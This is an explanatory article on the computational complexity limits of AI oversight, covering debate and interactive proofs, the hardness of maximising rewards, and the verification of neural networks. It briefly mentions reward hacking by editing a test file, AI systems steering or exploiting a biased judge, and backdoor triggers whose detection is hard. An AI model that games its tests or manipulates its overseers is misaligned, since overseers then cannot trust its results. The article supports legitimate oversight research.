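# Computational complexity limits of AI evaluation, debate and recursive oversight

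## Complexity classes and the limited judge

Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that measures how much time, memory and communication a problem requires, regardless of the program used to solve it. Developers train and test AI systems by having a person or a program judge their outputs, and AI safety researchers use complexity theory to study this supervision when the judge may be far less capable than the systems. The *judge*, or verifier, is the limited party that decides whether an answer is rewarded or accepted. An AI system that argues for an answer before the judge is a *prover*, and a prover with an opponent is a *debater*. Exact definitions of these roles let researchers prove theorems about which questions a judge can settle with help, what resources the judge and the AI systems need, and which guarantees no method of supervision can provide.

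### P, NP and coNP

A *decision problem* is a yes-or-no question that takes any of infinitely many inputs. "Can this Boolean formula come out true?" is a decision problem, known as satisfiability, and the formula is its input. Take a small one:

$$F = (x \lor y) \land (\lnot x \lor \lnot y \lor z) \land (\lnot x \lor y \lor \lnot z)$$

Each variable is true (1) or false (0), and ∨, ∧ and ¬ mean "or", "and" and "not". F is true when every bracket contains at least one true entry. Four of the eight possible assignments make F true: setting all three variables to 1, only x, only y, or only y and z.

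An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the input length n. At n = 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a million. By contrast, trying every assignment to a formula with 100 variables means checking about 10³⁰ assignments, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion per second. The class P contains the decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time on every input.

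NP contains the problems whose yes answers have short certificates that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. For satisfiability, the certificate is an assignment that makes the formula true. Setting all three variables to 1 shows that F can be true, and the checker only has to evaluate three brackets. If the correct answer is no, no certificate passes the check. Every problem in P is also in NP, because the checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself.

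In coNP, the no answers, rather than the yes answers, have short, easily checked evidence. "Is this formula false under every assignment?" is in coNP, since one satisfying assignment shows that the answer is no. Adding the brackets (x ∨ ¬y), (y ∨ z) and (¬y ∨ ¬z) to F gives a formula, G, that is never true, because x must be 1, so z must equal y, and the last two brackets rule that out. G is small enough for this three-step argument, but nobody knows a kind of short, easily checked evidence that covers every unsatisfiable formula, and most complexity theorists believe that none exists.

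In a delivery-route problem, proving that a route is the shortest can take far more computation than checking its length. *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, in Eurasia Review, recounts that on 18 March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a tour through 24,978 places in Sweden that measured 855,597 units. Anyone with the map data could check that length by adding up the distances. Proving that no shorter tour existed meant ruling out every competing tour, which took researchers another fourteen months. The full computation used the equivalent of about 85 years on a single computer.

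A *reduction* is a polynomial-time recipe that turns every input of one problem into an input of another with the same answer. Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) illustrates a hard problem with the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other, a "clique" of 300. Satisfiability reduces to the problem of finding cliques. To reduce F, we draw a dot for every entry in every bracket, eight dots in all, and join two dots if they come from different brackets and do not contradict each other, as x and ¬x would. Three dots all joined to each other correspond to one entry per bracket, and these entries can be true together. So F is satisfiable exactly when the drawing contains a clique of three. The recipe works for a formula with any number of brackets, so a fast algorithm for cliques would give a fast algorithm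 for satisfiability.

A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP. Satisfiability and clique are NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for either would prove that P equals NP. Membership in NP alone does not imply this difficulty. Mathematicians had known since the mid-1970s that testing whether a number is prime is in NP, and in 2002 three computer scientists in Kanpur showed that it is also in P (MIT Technology Review, *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science*, 2021).

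### The classes above NP

A certificate answers a question of the form "there is an assignment such that…", which logicians write with the quantifier ∃. A coNP question has the form "for all assignments…", written ∀. Harder questions alternate the two quantifiers and can be read as games. In one such game, the first player sets x, an opponent sets y, and the first player then sets z and wins if F is true. The first player can always win by setting x to 1 and copying the opponent's y into z, so ∃x ∀y ∃z F is true. If the first player has to set z before seeing y, the opponent can always win by setting y to 0 when x = 0 and to the opposite of z when x = 1, so ∃x ∃z ∀y F is false.

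The *polynomial hierarchy*, PH, consists of the classes defined by a fixed number of alternations between "there is" and "for all". NP is the first level. A problem on the second level, Σ₂P, has the form "there is an x such that for all y, a polynomial-time check succeeds", where x and y can be long strings. If P equalled NP, the whole hierarchy would collapse into P, because a polynomial-time computation could replace the innermost quantifier, then the next one, and so on outwards.

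When the number of alternations may grow with the input, the class becomes *PSPACE*, the problems solvable with memory polynomial in the input length, with no separate limit on running time. Polynomial memory is enough to decide the winner of a formula game because an algorithm can check one line of play at a time and store only the current one. F has eight possible endings, but the algorithm needs only three bits to store the current moves. A game with n variables has 2ⁿ endings and needs n bits, plus some bookkeeping. Deciding who wins these games is PSPACE-complete.

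EXP allows time exponential in a polynomial of n. It contains PSPACE, since a machine with s bits of memory has only about 2ˢ states and would loop for ever if it returned to one. NEXP is the exponential version of NP: its certificates may be exponentially long, and so may the time for checking them. A typical NEXP question is whether a formula is satisfiable when the formula is too long to write down and the input is a short program that lists its brackets. R, the class of *decidable* problems, sets no limit on resources and requires only that some algorithm always halts with the right answer. Whether an arbitrary program ever halts is a question outside R. The proved inclusions form a chain:

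$$\mathsf{P} \subseteq \mathsf{NP} \subseteq \mathsf{PH} \subseteq \mathsf{PSPACE} \subseteq \mathsf{EXP} \subseteq \mathsf{NEXP} \subseteq \mathsf{R}$$

Far fewer proofs show that two of these classes differ. By the time hierarchy theorem, enough extra time always makes new problems solvable, so P differs from EXP, NP from NEXP, and NEXP from R. At least one inclusion between P and EXP must therefore be strict, but nobody knows which. Nobody has proved that P differs from NP, NP from coNP, or even P from PSPACE; these are conjectures. The difference between PSPACE and NEXP is also a conjecture, one that Fortnow (2026) writes in *Open No More* that complexity theorists believe. Writing on AI oversight does not always distinguish theorems from conjectures. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed training AI systems by having them debate, presents the inclusion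 of #P in PSPACE as strict. #P is the class of problems that involve counting certificates (F has four). The inclusion may well be strict, but nobody has proved it.

Most impossibility results about judges depend on unproven assumptions, such as P ≠ PSPACE. If P equalled PSPACE, a polynomial-time judge could solve every PSPACE problem without help from provers.

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced algorithms for 3-SAT, satisfiability with at most three entries per bracket, that would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that the worst-case time for 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Outside specialists were still examining the claims in late November, according to Eurasia Review. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% because of the claimed refutation,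 then raised it to 96% when both companies published proofs of an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. He thought a proof of P ≠ NP itself might follow soon, but Fortnow, on Computational Complexity in December, told readers not to expect one soon. NP-hard problems would remain NP-hard even if the algorithms are correct. A faster 3-SAT algorithm would reduce the time needed to solve them, though perhaps not by much in practice. For example, a running time of 2 to the power √n would refute the hypothesis but still require about 10³⁰ steps at n = 10,000.

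### Two models of a human judge

Proving anything about a human judge requires replacing the human with a mathematical object. Irving and colleagues use an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm H, which reads a question and the AI systems' statements and outputs one bit. This model can overstate what a human can compute, since an algorithm that takes n¹⁰ steps runs in polynomial time but needs 10³⁰ steps on a text of a thousand characters. It is also artificial because H is a program whose code both provers and theorists can analyze. Irving and colleagues call the resulting comparisons between complexity classes "analogies only".

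The alternative is an *oracle*, a black box that answers any question in a single step. A *human-judgment oracle* returns a human's answer to a question without showing how the human reached it. This seems the more realistic model for a question such as which of two summaries is more useful, because nobody can write down the human's procedure. The answers can still be wrong. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that human biases correlate across time and across judges, so asking again or asking someone else may not remove an error. It also lists as an open problem how to stop AI systems from choosing oracle queries that exploit such biases.

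If a judge can ask questions but cannot look inside the box, we can prove that a prover's help can reduce the number of questions needed. Suppose a person finds at most one setting of three switches acceptable and, when shown a setting, will answer only "acceptable" or "not acceptable". A judge working alone may need all eight questions to find out whether an acceptable setting exists, because after seven refusals the eighth could still be acceptable or not. With n switches, the judge may need 2ⁿ questions. A prover who knows the acceptable setting can name it, and the judge then needs only one question to check it. This gap is proved, whereas the gap between P and NP is conjectured, but the proof applies only to judges who cannot look inside. With F, the judge can see the brackets and reason about them, and no one has shown that such reasoning always fails.

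A *relativising result* is a theorem that stays true when every party is given access to the same arbitrary oracle. The walk through the game tree relativises because the argument still works, unchanged, when a question to the oracle replaces the final check of the formula. P = NP is true relative to some oracles and false relative to others, so no relativising argument can settle whether P = NP. If the judge's decisions depend on human judgments that nobody can write out as code, an oversight protocol needs a guarantee that relativises, at least to the oracle that stands for those judgments.

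### Interactive proofs

In an *interactive proof*, a judge with polynomial time and a source of random bits exchanges messages with an untrusted prover of unlimited computational power. The protocol must have both completeness and soundness. *Completeness* means that an honest prover can get a correct claim accepted. *Soundness* means that the judge rejects a false claim, with high probability or (in some later variants) on average, whatever the dishonest prover does. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since the judge could accept every claim to get perfect completeness or reject every claim to get perfect soundness.

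An NP certificate is the simplest case, with one message and no randomness. The prover sends an assignment for F and the judge checks it; for G every assignment fails, so no prover can succeed. By asking random questions, the judge can also check claims that have no short certificate. Suppose someone says that two drinks taste different. The judge secretly flips a coin to choose one, pours it and asks which it is. If the drinks are identical, each answer is right with probability one half, and the chance of twenty right answers in a row is less than one in a million. With a single prover, such proofs exist for exactly the problems in PSPACE, although Fortnow notes that the proof of this result does not relativise.

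### Optimal play and what it costs

Theorems about what a judge could settle usually assume *optimal play*, meaning that each AI system uses the best strategy that exists, however much computation it takes to find. In the game on F, the winning strategy can be written in one line. But with 300 variables the game has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ endings, and the players may have no better method than searching much of the game tree, even though the judge still only reads a formula with the moves filled in. Irving and colleagues grant their models arbitrary computational power for the theorem, but say they do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. More recent protocols try to limit the computation the players need, with partial success. One recent debate protocol depends on a strategy that may require an exponential-time algorithm. AISI lists this question as open but suspects that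 the strategy does require one.

A player too weak to find the best moves causes different failures in interactive proofs and debates. In an interactive proof with one prover, soundness holds against every prover, so a prover who cannot find the right messages only fails to get true claims accepted. In a debate, the judge relies on the opponent to expose a false claim. If finding the flaw takes more computation than the opponent has, the false claim can win, which violates soundness.

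### Worst case and average case

All the classes above concern the worst case. If a problem is NP-hard and P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time algorithm fails on some inputs, but this doesn't establish how many or whether they arise in practice. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) points out that current tools solve or closely approximate many practical instances of NP-complete problems, and researchers solved one very large instance, the Swedish tour, exactly. Worst-case progress can also have little practical effect. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that the algorithm behind the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis will never beat the standard method in working satisfiability solvers.

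A problem has *average-case* hardness if no efficient algorithm succeeds on more than a certain share of its inputs under a stated probability distribution. Cryptography depends on this kind of hardness, since a code is useless if only a few rare keys are hard to break. Researchers don't know whether the worst-case hardness of NP implies average-case hardness. Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) describes research into how often hard problems are hard, among other questions.

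A worst-case impossibility theorem rules out a guarantee for all inputs of a given kind, but it doesn't give an error rate for the inputs evaluators actually use. A worst-case guarantee is far more useful to them because it covers even inputs that an adversary selects. Average-case results fall in between, since they hold only while inputs come from the assumed distribution. If a judge errs on one input in a hundred, its error rate on a random sample will be about 1%. But a capable AI system that chooses which problems to raise or which arguments to make may be able to steer the judge to an input it gets wrong every time, in which case the 1% figure offers no protection.

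## Maximising an arbitrary reward function is NP-hard

Developers often supervise an AI system with a *reward function*, a program that reads a task and an output and returns a number. They train the system to produce outputs with high rewards, or sample many outputs and keep the one with the highest reward. If the program runs in polynomial time, the judge can compute the reward of any single output efficiently, but finding the output with the highest possible reward is much harder.

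### The reduction from 3-SAT

Let the task be a 3-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses. An output is an assignment to the variables, and its reward is the number of clauses it makes true. A few lines of code can compute this reward in one pass through the formula.

Suppose an algorithm A could find, in polynomial time, a highest-scoring output for every efficiently computable reward. To decide whether a formula is satisfiable, we would run A on it and score the assignment A returns. A score of m means the assignment satisfies the formula. A lower score means no assignment does, because A always returns one with the highest score. So A would solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, which is impossible unless P = NP.

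The proof needs only one reward function, so excluding strange or contrived rewards would not remove the difficulty. But it needs an unlimited supply of formulas, because a program can answer any single formula immediately if the best assignment is written into it. The term "NP-hard" therefore does not apply to a single benchmark question.

If P equalled NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could maximise every efficiently computable reward. For example, if the reward is the number of clauses satisfied in a formula with 50 variables and 100 clauses, binary search finds the maximum with seven questions of the form "does some assignment satisfy at least t clauses?" Another 50 questions, one per variable, then build an assignment that reaches it. Each question is in NP, so it could be answered in polynomial time if P equalled NP.

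The following formula is small enough to work by hand:

$$\begin{aligned}K = {} & (x \lor y \lor z) \land (x \lor y \lor \lnot z) \land (x \lor \lnot y \lor z) \land (x \lor \lnot y \lor \lnot z) \\ & \land (\lnot x \lor y \lor z) \land (\lnot x \lor y \lor \lnot z) \land (\lnot x \lor \lnot y \lor \lnot z)\end{aligned}$$

A clause with three entries is false only when all three entries are false, so each clause of K rules out exactly one of the eight assignments.

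| x, y, z | False clause | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | x ∨ y ∨ z | 6 |
| 0, 0, 1 | x ∨ y ∨ ¬z | 6 |
| 0, 1, 0 | x ∨ ¬y ∨ z | 6 |
| 0, 1, 1 | x ∨ ¬y ∨ ¬z | 6 |
| 1, 0, 0 | ¬x ∨ y ∨ z | 6 |
| 1, 0, 1 | ¬x ∨ y ∨ ¬z | 6 |
| 1, 1, 0 | none | 7 |
| 1, 1, 1 | ¬x ∨ ¬y ∨ ¬z | 6 |

A search that starts from 0, 0, 0 and changes one variable at a time gets no guidance from the reward, since all three neighbours also score 6. Reasoning from the clauses works better here. The first four can all be true only if x is 1, the next two then require y to be 1, and the last requires z to be 0. On large formulas this reasoning can split into exponentially many cases, and nobody knows a method that always avoids this.

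### Settling for less than the maximum

A developer might accept an output that is close to the best. If every clause has three entries on three different variables, a random assignment makes each clause false with probability 1/8, so it satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average. For K, which has seven clauses, the average reward is 49/8. A simple algorithm always satisfies at least 7/8 of the clauses. It sets the variables one at a time, each time choosing the value that gives the higher expected score if the remaining variables are set at random.

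Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that, for any constant ε above zero, it is NP-hard to find an assignment that satisfies a fraction 7/8 + ε of the clauses, even if the formula is satisfiable. With a million clauses, a random assignment satisfies 875,000 on average. A polynomial-time algorithm that always satisfied at least 88% of the clauses in a satisfiable formula would prove that P = NP.

The simple reduction above is too weak to show this, because the best assignment to an unsatisfiable formula may leave only one clause unsatisfied, and an approximation algorithm could fail to distinguish that formula from a satisfiable one. Håstad's proof uses certificates written in a redundant form, so that a checker who reads only three bits at random places still has a good chance of catching an error. The possible checks become the clauses of a new formula. If the original formula is satisfiable, so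 is the new one. Otherwise, every assignment leaves at least nearly 1/8 of the new formula's clauses unsatisfied. An algorithm guaranteed to satisfy 88% of the clauses in any satisfiable formula would therefore reveal whether the original formula is satisfiable.

Pass-or-fail rewards are harder to approximate than rewards that give partial credit for each satisfied clause. If the reward is 1 when the assignment satisfies every clause and 0 otherwise, an algorithm that guaranteed even a millionth of the maximum would have to return a satisfying assignment whenever one exists, so it would decide 3-SAT. Partial credit has the same perfect assignments when the formula is satisfiable, but it lets an efficient algorithm guarantee a fraction of the maximum. Partial-credit scores are also easy to misread, because a model that satisfies 87.5% of the clauses may have done no better than guessing.

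### Rewards earned over many steps

An AI agent usually takes a series of actions whose results depend partly on chance. The standard model is a *Markov decision process*, a list of states and actions with a probability for each next state and a reward for each step. If the list is written out in full, planning is easy, because we can start at the last step, compute the best action in every state, and work backwards. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, this takes about a billion multiplications. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed that the problem is P-complete, which means that it can be solved in polynomial time but that splitting the work among many processors probably can't make it dramatically faster.

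Realistic environments have too many states to list. A state described by 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible values, even if the program that computes the next state is short. Planning in such environments is NP-hard even when nothing is random, because the task could be to set the variables of a formula one after another, with a reward at the end if the formula is satisfied. Michael Littman proved in 1997 that when chance is involved, deciding whether a plan succeeds with a given probability is PSPACE-complete for a polynomial number of steps and EXP-complete without that limit. The EXP result rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without any unproved assumption, because P is known to differ from EXP.

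If the agent can't see the full state, maximising reward can be hard even when the list of states is short. An example is a game on F, the three-clause formula from the previous section. One clause is chosen at random and hidden from the agent. The agent sets x, sees a coin flip that sets y, and then sets z. It earns 1 if the hidden clause is true. Any clause might be the hidden one, so the agent can be sure of the reward only if it makes all three true however the coin lands. It can do this by setting x to 1 and z to the value of y. If the coin flip is hidden too, the best expected reward falls to 5/6.

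The same construction handles any formula game with alternating moves. The state only has to record the hidden clause, the current step and whether the clause is already true, so 100 clauses and 30 variables need about 6,000 states. Planning would be easy for an agent that could see the hidden clause. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that it is PSPACE-complete for an agent that can't, or NP-complete if the agent observes nothing at all. They also gave evidence that even unlimited computation in advance would not generally produce an optimal policy that runs with polynomial time and memory. This is relevant to training, which is a form of computation in advance.

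### Certifying that no output scores higher

One output with a reward of at least t is enough to show that such a reward is possible. Irving and colleagues compare this kind of supervision, where a judge checks a single answer, to NP. Deciding whether every possible output scores at most t is a coNP problem. If NP differs from coNP, some true claims of this form have no short, easily checked proof.

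Adding the missing clause (¬x ∨ ¬y ∨ z) to K gives a formula whose maximum reward is 7 out of 8. One assignment with reward 7 proves that 7 is possible, but proving that 8 is impossible takes an argument about all eight assignments. Here the argument is that each assignment breaks exactly one clause, but few formulas are this regular.

In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a satisfiability solver to colour the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 red or blue so that no three numbers of the same colour satisfy a² + b² = c². Storing this colouring takes one bit per number, or about a kilobyte. They also used the solver to prove that no such colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,825, and that proof took up about 200 terabytes.

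The highest score in an evaluation is therefore only a lower bound on what is achievable. Suppose a formula has 40 variables and a single satisfying assignment. Ten thousand random attempts have about one chance in a hundred million of finding it, so their failure would be almost no evidence about whether the task is possible. An evaluator can also build tasks where a perfect score exists but is very hard to reach, for instance by multiplying two large secret primes and rewarding a model for naming the factors. If every model scores zero, the evaluator learns that these models failed with the effort spent, but a stronger model, or one of the same models with more attempts, might still succeed.

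Evaluators can sometimes prove an upper bound on the reward from the task's structure. Without such a proof, a claim that a dangerous task is out of reach has to rest on the systems and search methods they tried. Proving that a particular network never produces a high-scoring output is a separate problem, since the network may be unable to produce outputs that other systems could find.

### Solvers and networks that succeed anyway

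The theorem concerns only the worst case. It is consistent with practical solvers handling many very large formulas, and with trained networks earning high rewards on tasks whose general form is NP-hard. A system could find the best output for 99.9% of the tasks its users give it and still fail on others.

Some restrictions on the tasks remove the difficulty, but others remove only part of it. When every clause has at most two entries, a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether some assignment satisfies them all, but finding the largest number of clauses that one assignment can satisfy is still NP-hard. So even if a developer knows that perfect outputs are easy to find when they exist, they can't infer that the best output is easy to find when no perfect one exists.

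So the theorem doesn't affect empirical claims about performance. It does undermine a common simplification in arguments about AI training, that a system trained on a reward will have found the reward's maximum, because training may have stopped far below it. NP-hardness also doesn't protect a flawed reward from exploitation. If a coding task's reward counts passed tests and the model can edit the test file, it can get a perfect score without a difficult search.

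### The claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness alone doesn't determine how long the hardest formulas take. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), as Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi stated it in 1999, gives a minimum: for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the algorithm that OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 counts the satisfying assignments of a formula with any fixed clause length in time

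$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\, 2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The exponent eventually falls below cn for every positive c, as a refutation requires, but it does so very slowly. With a hidden constant of 1 and base-2 logarithms, the exponent is about 1.05n at n = 1,000, which is worse than trying every assignment, and still 0.66n at n = 2¹⁰⁰.

The evidence for the claims is strong but incomplete. The proof-checking program Lean accepted a version of OpenAI's proof with a slightly weaker bound, which is still enough to refute ETH if the exponent grows more slowly than n. A Lean check makes logical errors unlikely, but it does not show that the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper. AI models made that comparison for Anthropic's proof, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT are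 organising an independent review, but they asked that nobody treat their participation as certification, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. Williams, who had publicly doubted ETH for years, told AFP that he felt vindicated (The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026).

Novaknown wrote on 28 November that no human had yet confirmed the proofs. That may understate their scrutiny, since the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simplified proofs within days of the announcement. Fortnow had not verified the argument himself but thought it safe to assume that ETH is false. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) more cautiously describes the results as "still under review".

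Even if the proofs are correct, nobody will run these algorithms. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, extracted the constants from OpenAI's proof. When the number of clauses m is proportional to the number of variables n, the proof guarantees no gain over trying every assignment unless n + m exceeds 2 to the power of a billion. Anthropic's algorithm does somewhat better. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improved it so that, for formulas with as many clauses as variables, its proved bound could overtake the best known methods at about 2⁴²⁰ clauses. The observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. His paper is a single-author preprint written with Anthropic's models, so these figures need checking too.

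Majdoddin also shows that the method can count the assignments that satisfy exactly j clauses, for every j. These counts give the full distribution of the reward used in this section, including its maximum. The running time is 2 to the power O(m/√log m), so for formulas with few clauses per variable, certifying that no assignment scores above t would take less than exponential time. This does not extend to formulas with many clauses per variable, and a formula would need about 2¹⁰¹⁶ clauses before the method beat existing algorithms for finding the maximum.

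None of the hardness results above depends on ETH. If ETH is false, this changes only the conclusions about exact running times. For example, researchers have used ETH to argue that finding the largest clique among n people takes time exponential in n. That argument would fail, though its conclusion could still be true for another reason.

Many problems would get faster algorithms through reductions that barely increase the number of variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists Vertex Cover and Independent Set among them, but reports no known reduction of this kind for several problems whose solution must be a connected network. According to Computational Complexity, the claims also give nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because its reduction to 3-SAT adds too many variables.

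*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that a slightly weaker assumption can replace ETH in most of these arguments. The Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990, states that no algorithm solves satisfiability on inputs of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)), for any constant ε above zero. The new algorithms do not contradict it, since their exponent eventually exceeds n^c for every constant c below 1. The paper also uses the hypothesis to derive a lower bound for approximate maximisation. For some constant ρ above zero, telling a satisfiable formula from one in which every assignment breaks at least a fraction ρ of the m clauses takes more than 2^(m^(1−ε)) steps. Although ρ may be far smaller than Håstad's 1/8, the bound rules out even algorithms that are much slower than polynomial.

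For AI oversight, the more immediate effect may be on cryptography. A follow-on preprint builds on the claimed algorithms to attack the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, which underlies widely used encryption and signature schemes. That attack is also under review. Guan and colleagues cite the preprint, and they give such results as a reason to prefer oversight protocols whose soundness needs no cryptographic assumption.

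## Guaranteeing a model's behaviour on every input

Showing that no possible output earns a high reward is often infeasible, but an evaluator with a particular trained model can ask the narrower question of whether that model ever produces a bad output. For example, a bank might want to be sure that its credit model never lowers an applicant's score because their income went up. Testing can find a violation, but a guarantee has to cover the inputs nobody tried. An evaluator can try to prove such a guarantee if they have the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. Otherwise, they can only run the model and judge its outputs.

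### Why small networks are hard to verify

A *ReLU network* consists of nodes that each take a weighted sum of their inputs, add a constant, and output the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that it is NP-complete to find an input that violates a stated property of such a network, for example an upper limit on its output. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) illustrates the reason by turning any 3-SAT formula into a network that counts satisfied clauses.

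Each variable x gets one input, a real number z. Two nodes then compute

$$t(z) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z - \tfrac12) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z - 1),$$

which is 0 up to z = ½, climbs to 1 at z = 1 and stays there. This stands for "x is true", and a mirror-image pair of nodes stands for "x is false". For each clause, another pair adds up the three entries and caps the sum at 1. A last node adds up the clauses.

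For K, the seven-clause formula from the previous section, the network has three inputs and 27 further nodes. On each assignment it outputs the reward listed there, 7 for (1, 1, 0) and 6 for the rest. Inputs between 0 and 1 can't raise the maximum, because no input gives a higher output than the assignment we get by rounding it. For example, (½, ½, ½) gives 0. So the claim "the output never exceeds 6.5" is false, but only because K is satisfiable. The recipe needs 4n + 2m + 1 further nodes for n variables and m clauses, so a fast way to find violations would give a fast algorithm for 3-SAT.

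A violation also has a short certificate, a list of which nodes are on (positive) and which are off, so deciding whether a violation exists is in NP. With that list fixed, the network computes a linear function, and linear programming can check in polynomial time whether some input fits the list and breaks the limit. Certifying that no violation exists means ruling out every list, and N nodes allow up to 2^N of them. This is coNP-complete, much like certifying a maximum reward, and a true guarantee may likewise have no short proof.

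Exact verification still works on some useful networks. Katz and colleagues proved properties of prototype aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU nodes each, even though 300 nodes allow about 10⁹⁰ combinations of on and off. Over a limited range of inputs, many nodes are always on or always off, so a verifier can discard many combinations at once. Wurm reports that a yearly competition compares the current tools. Wurm also cites a result by Soltanalian showing that a little random noise in the weights does not, in general, remove the hard cases. Even after random noise is added to every weight and bias, no exact verifier runs in expected polynomial time unless randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem efficiently.

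Some security questions about the same networks are even harder. A backdoor is a trigger pattern that forces a chosen verdict whatever input it is added to. Wurm shows that detecting one is Σ₂P-complete when the trigger uses a fixed set of values. The question has the form "there is a trigger such that for all inputs…", which puts it one level above ordinary verification in the polynomial hierarchy. Unless the hierarchy collapses, an evaluator can't settle it with polynomially many calls to a standard verifier.

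### Transformers and unlimited computation

Language models take text of varying length, unlike ReLU networks, which have a fixed number of inputs. Most language models are transformers, in which each position in the text draws information from other positions through *attention*. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) study simplified transformers in which each attention step copies from the single highest-scoring position instead of taking a weighted average, as real models do. They prove that deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete, so it requires memory exponential in the size of the transformer. Deciding whether two such transformers accept the same texts is also EXPSPACE-complete. A developer might want to check this for a model and its compressed copy. EXPSPACE is provably larger than PSPACE, so these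 problems have no polynomial-time algorithm even if P equals NP.

The difficulty arises because a small transformer can check the structure of a very long text. In one of the paper's examples, the text lists sixteen cells numbered 0000 to 1111, each followed by a symbol, and the transformer checks that the numbers go up by one and that neighbouring symbols form permitted pairs. With N-bit numbers, the text can describe 2^N cells of a computer's memory, then the same cells after one step of computation, and so on. The transformer accepts the text only if every step is correct. Such a computation can run for about 2^(2^N) steps, and the shortest accepted text may have about as many symbols, which is about 10³⁰⁸ when N = 10.

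The EXPSPACE theorem overstates the difficulty for models with a realistic limit on input length, because it relies on texts that nobody will ever type. If the longest permitted input is polynomial in the size of the model, an offending input is a short certificate, since an evaluator can confirm it by running the model on it. The search for one is then back in NP, although NP-hard problems are still difficult.

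Models that write intermediate notes before answering can exceed any fixed amount of computation. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Strobl, 2024) mentions a 2019 proof that transformers with such a chain of thought are *Turing-complete*, meaning that they can carry out any computation a program can, given unlimited time and room for notes. Rice's theorem (1953) therefore limits verification: no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all such functions have the property or none do.

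The proof is a reduction from the halting problem. Suppose a verifier could decide for any program whether it ever deletes the user's files. Given a program P, we could write a new program that runs P in isolation and deletes the files if P halts. The verifier could then determine whether P halts by checking the new program, but no algorithm can do this for every P. If P searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, certifying that the new program never deletes the files would prove Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742.

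Rice's theorem covers only what a program does. Properties of its text, such as having fewer than a hundred lines, are easy to check. The theorem also rules out only a verifier that works for every program. We can still prove that a program which prints "no" and stops is harmless, and people have proved much more about much longer programs.

### From hard problems to "alignment is unverifiable"

Some writers infer from such theorems that nobody can verify that a powerful AI system is safe. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) claims that checking safety is coNP-complete and that safe AI through machine learning is logically impossible. Yao's formal results assume that the system can fit any yes-or-no pattern on a large set of inputs, and that it counts as safe only if no input leads to catastrophe. They also assume that a higher error rate never lowers the risk, and that society's tolerance for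 error shrinks towards zero as capability grows.

Even with these assumptions, the conclusion doesn't follow from coNP-completeness, because "worst case" can refer either to inputs or to networks. Yao asks for safety on the worst input to one network, whereas the hardness theorem concerns the worst network. If P differs from NP, every fast verifier fails on some networks, but a developer only needs a proof for the one they designed and trained, and the theorem doesn't rule out that this network is easy to verify. The paper even concludes that no system can be both AI and safety-critical, which is hard to reconcile with the collision-avoidance proofs.

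Yao also claims that the hardness persists when we tolerate some error, but one of the paper's definitions allows no failures. It calls a policy ε-robustly safe if, for every input x, all inputs within distance ε of x lead to safe outputs. Since x is within distance ε of itself, this is the same as safety on every input. A developer who can accept a failure rate of one in a million has a different problem, for which random testing is an option. The paper is a preprint, and Yao said in June 2025 that a Lean check of its core theorems was still in progress.

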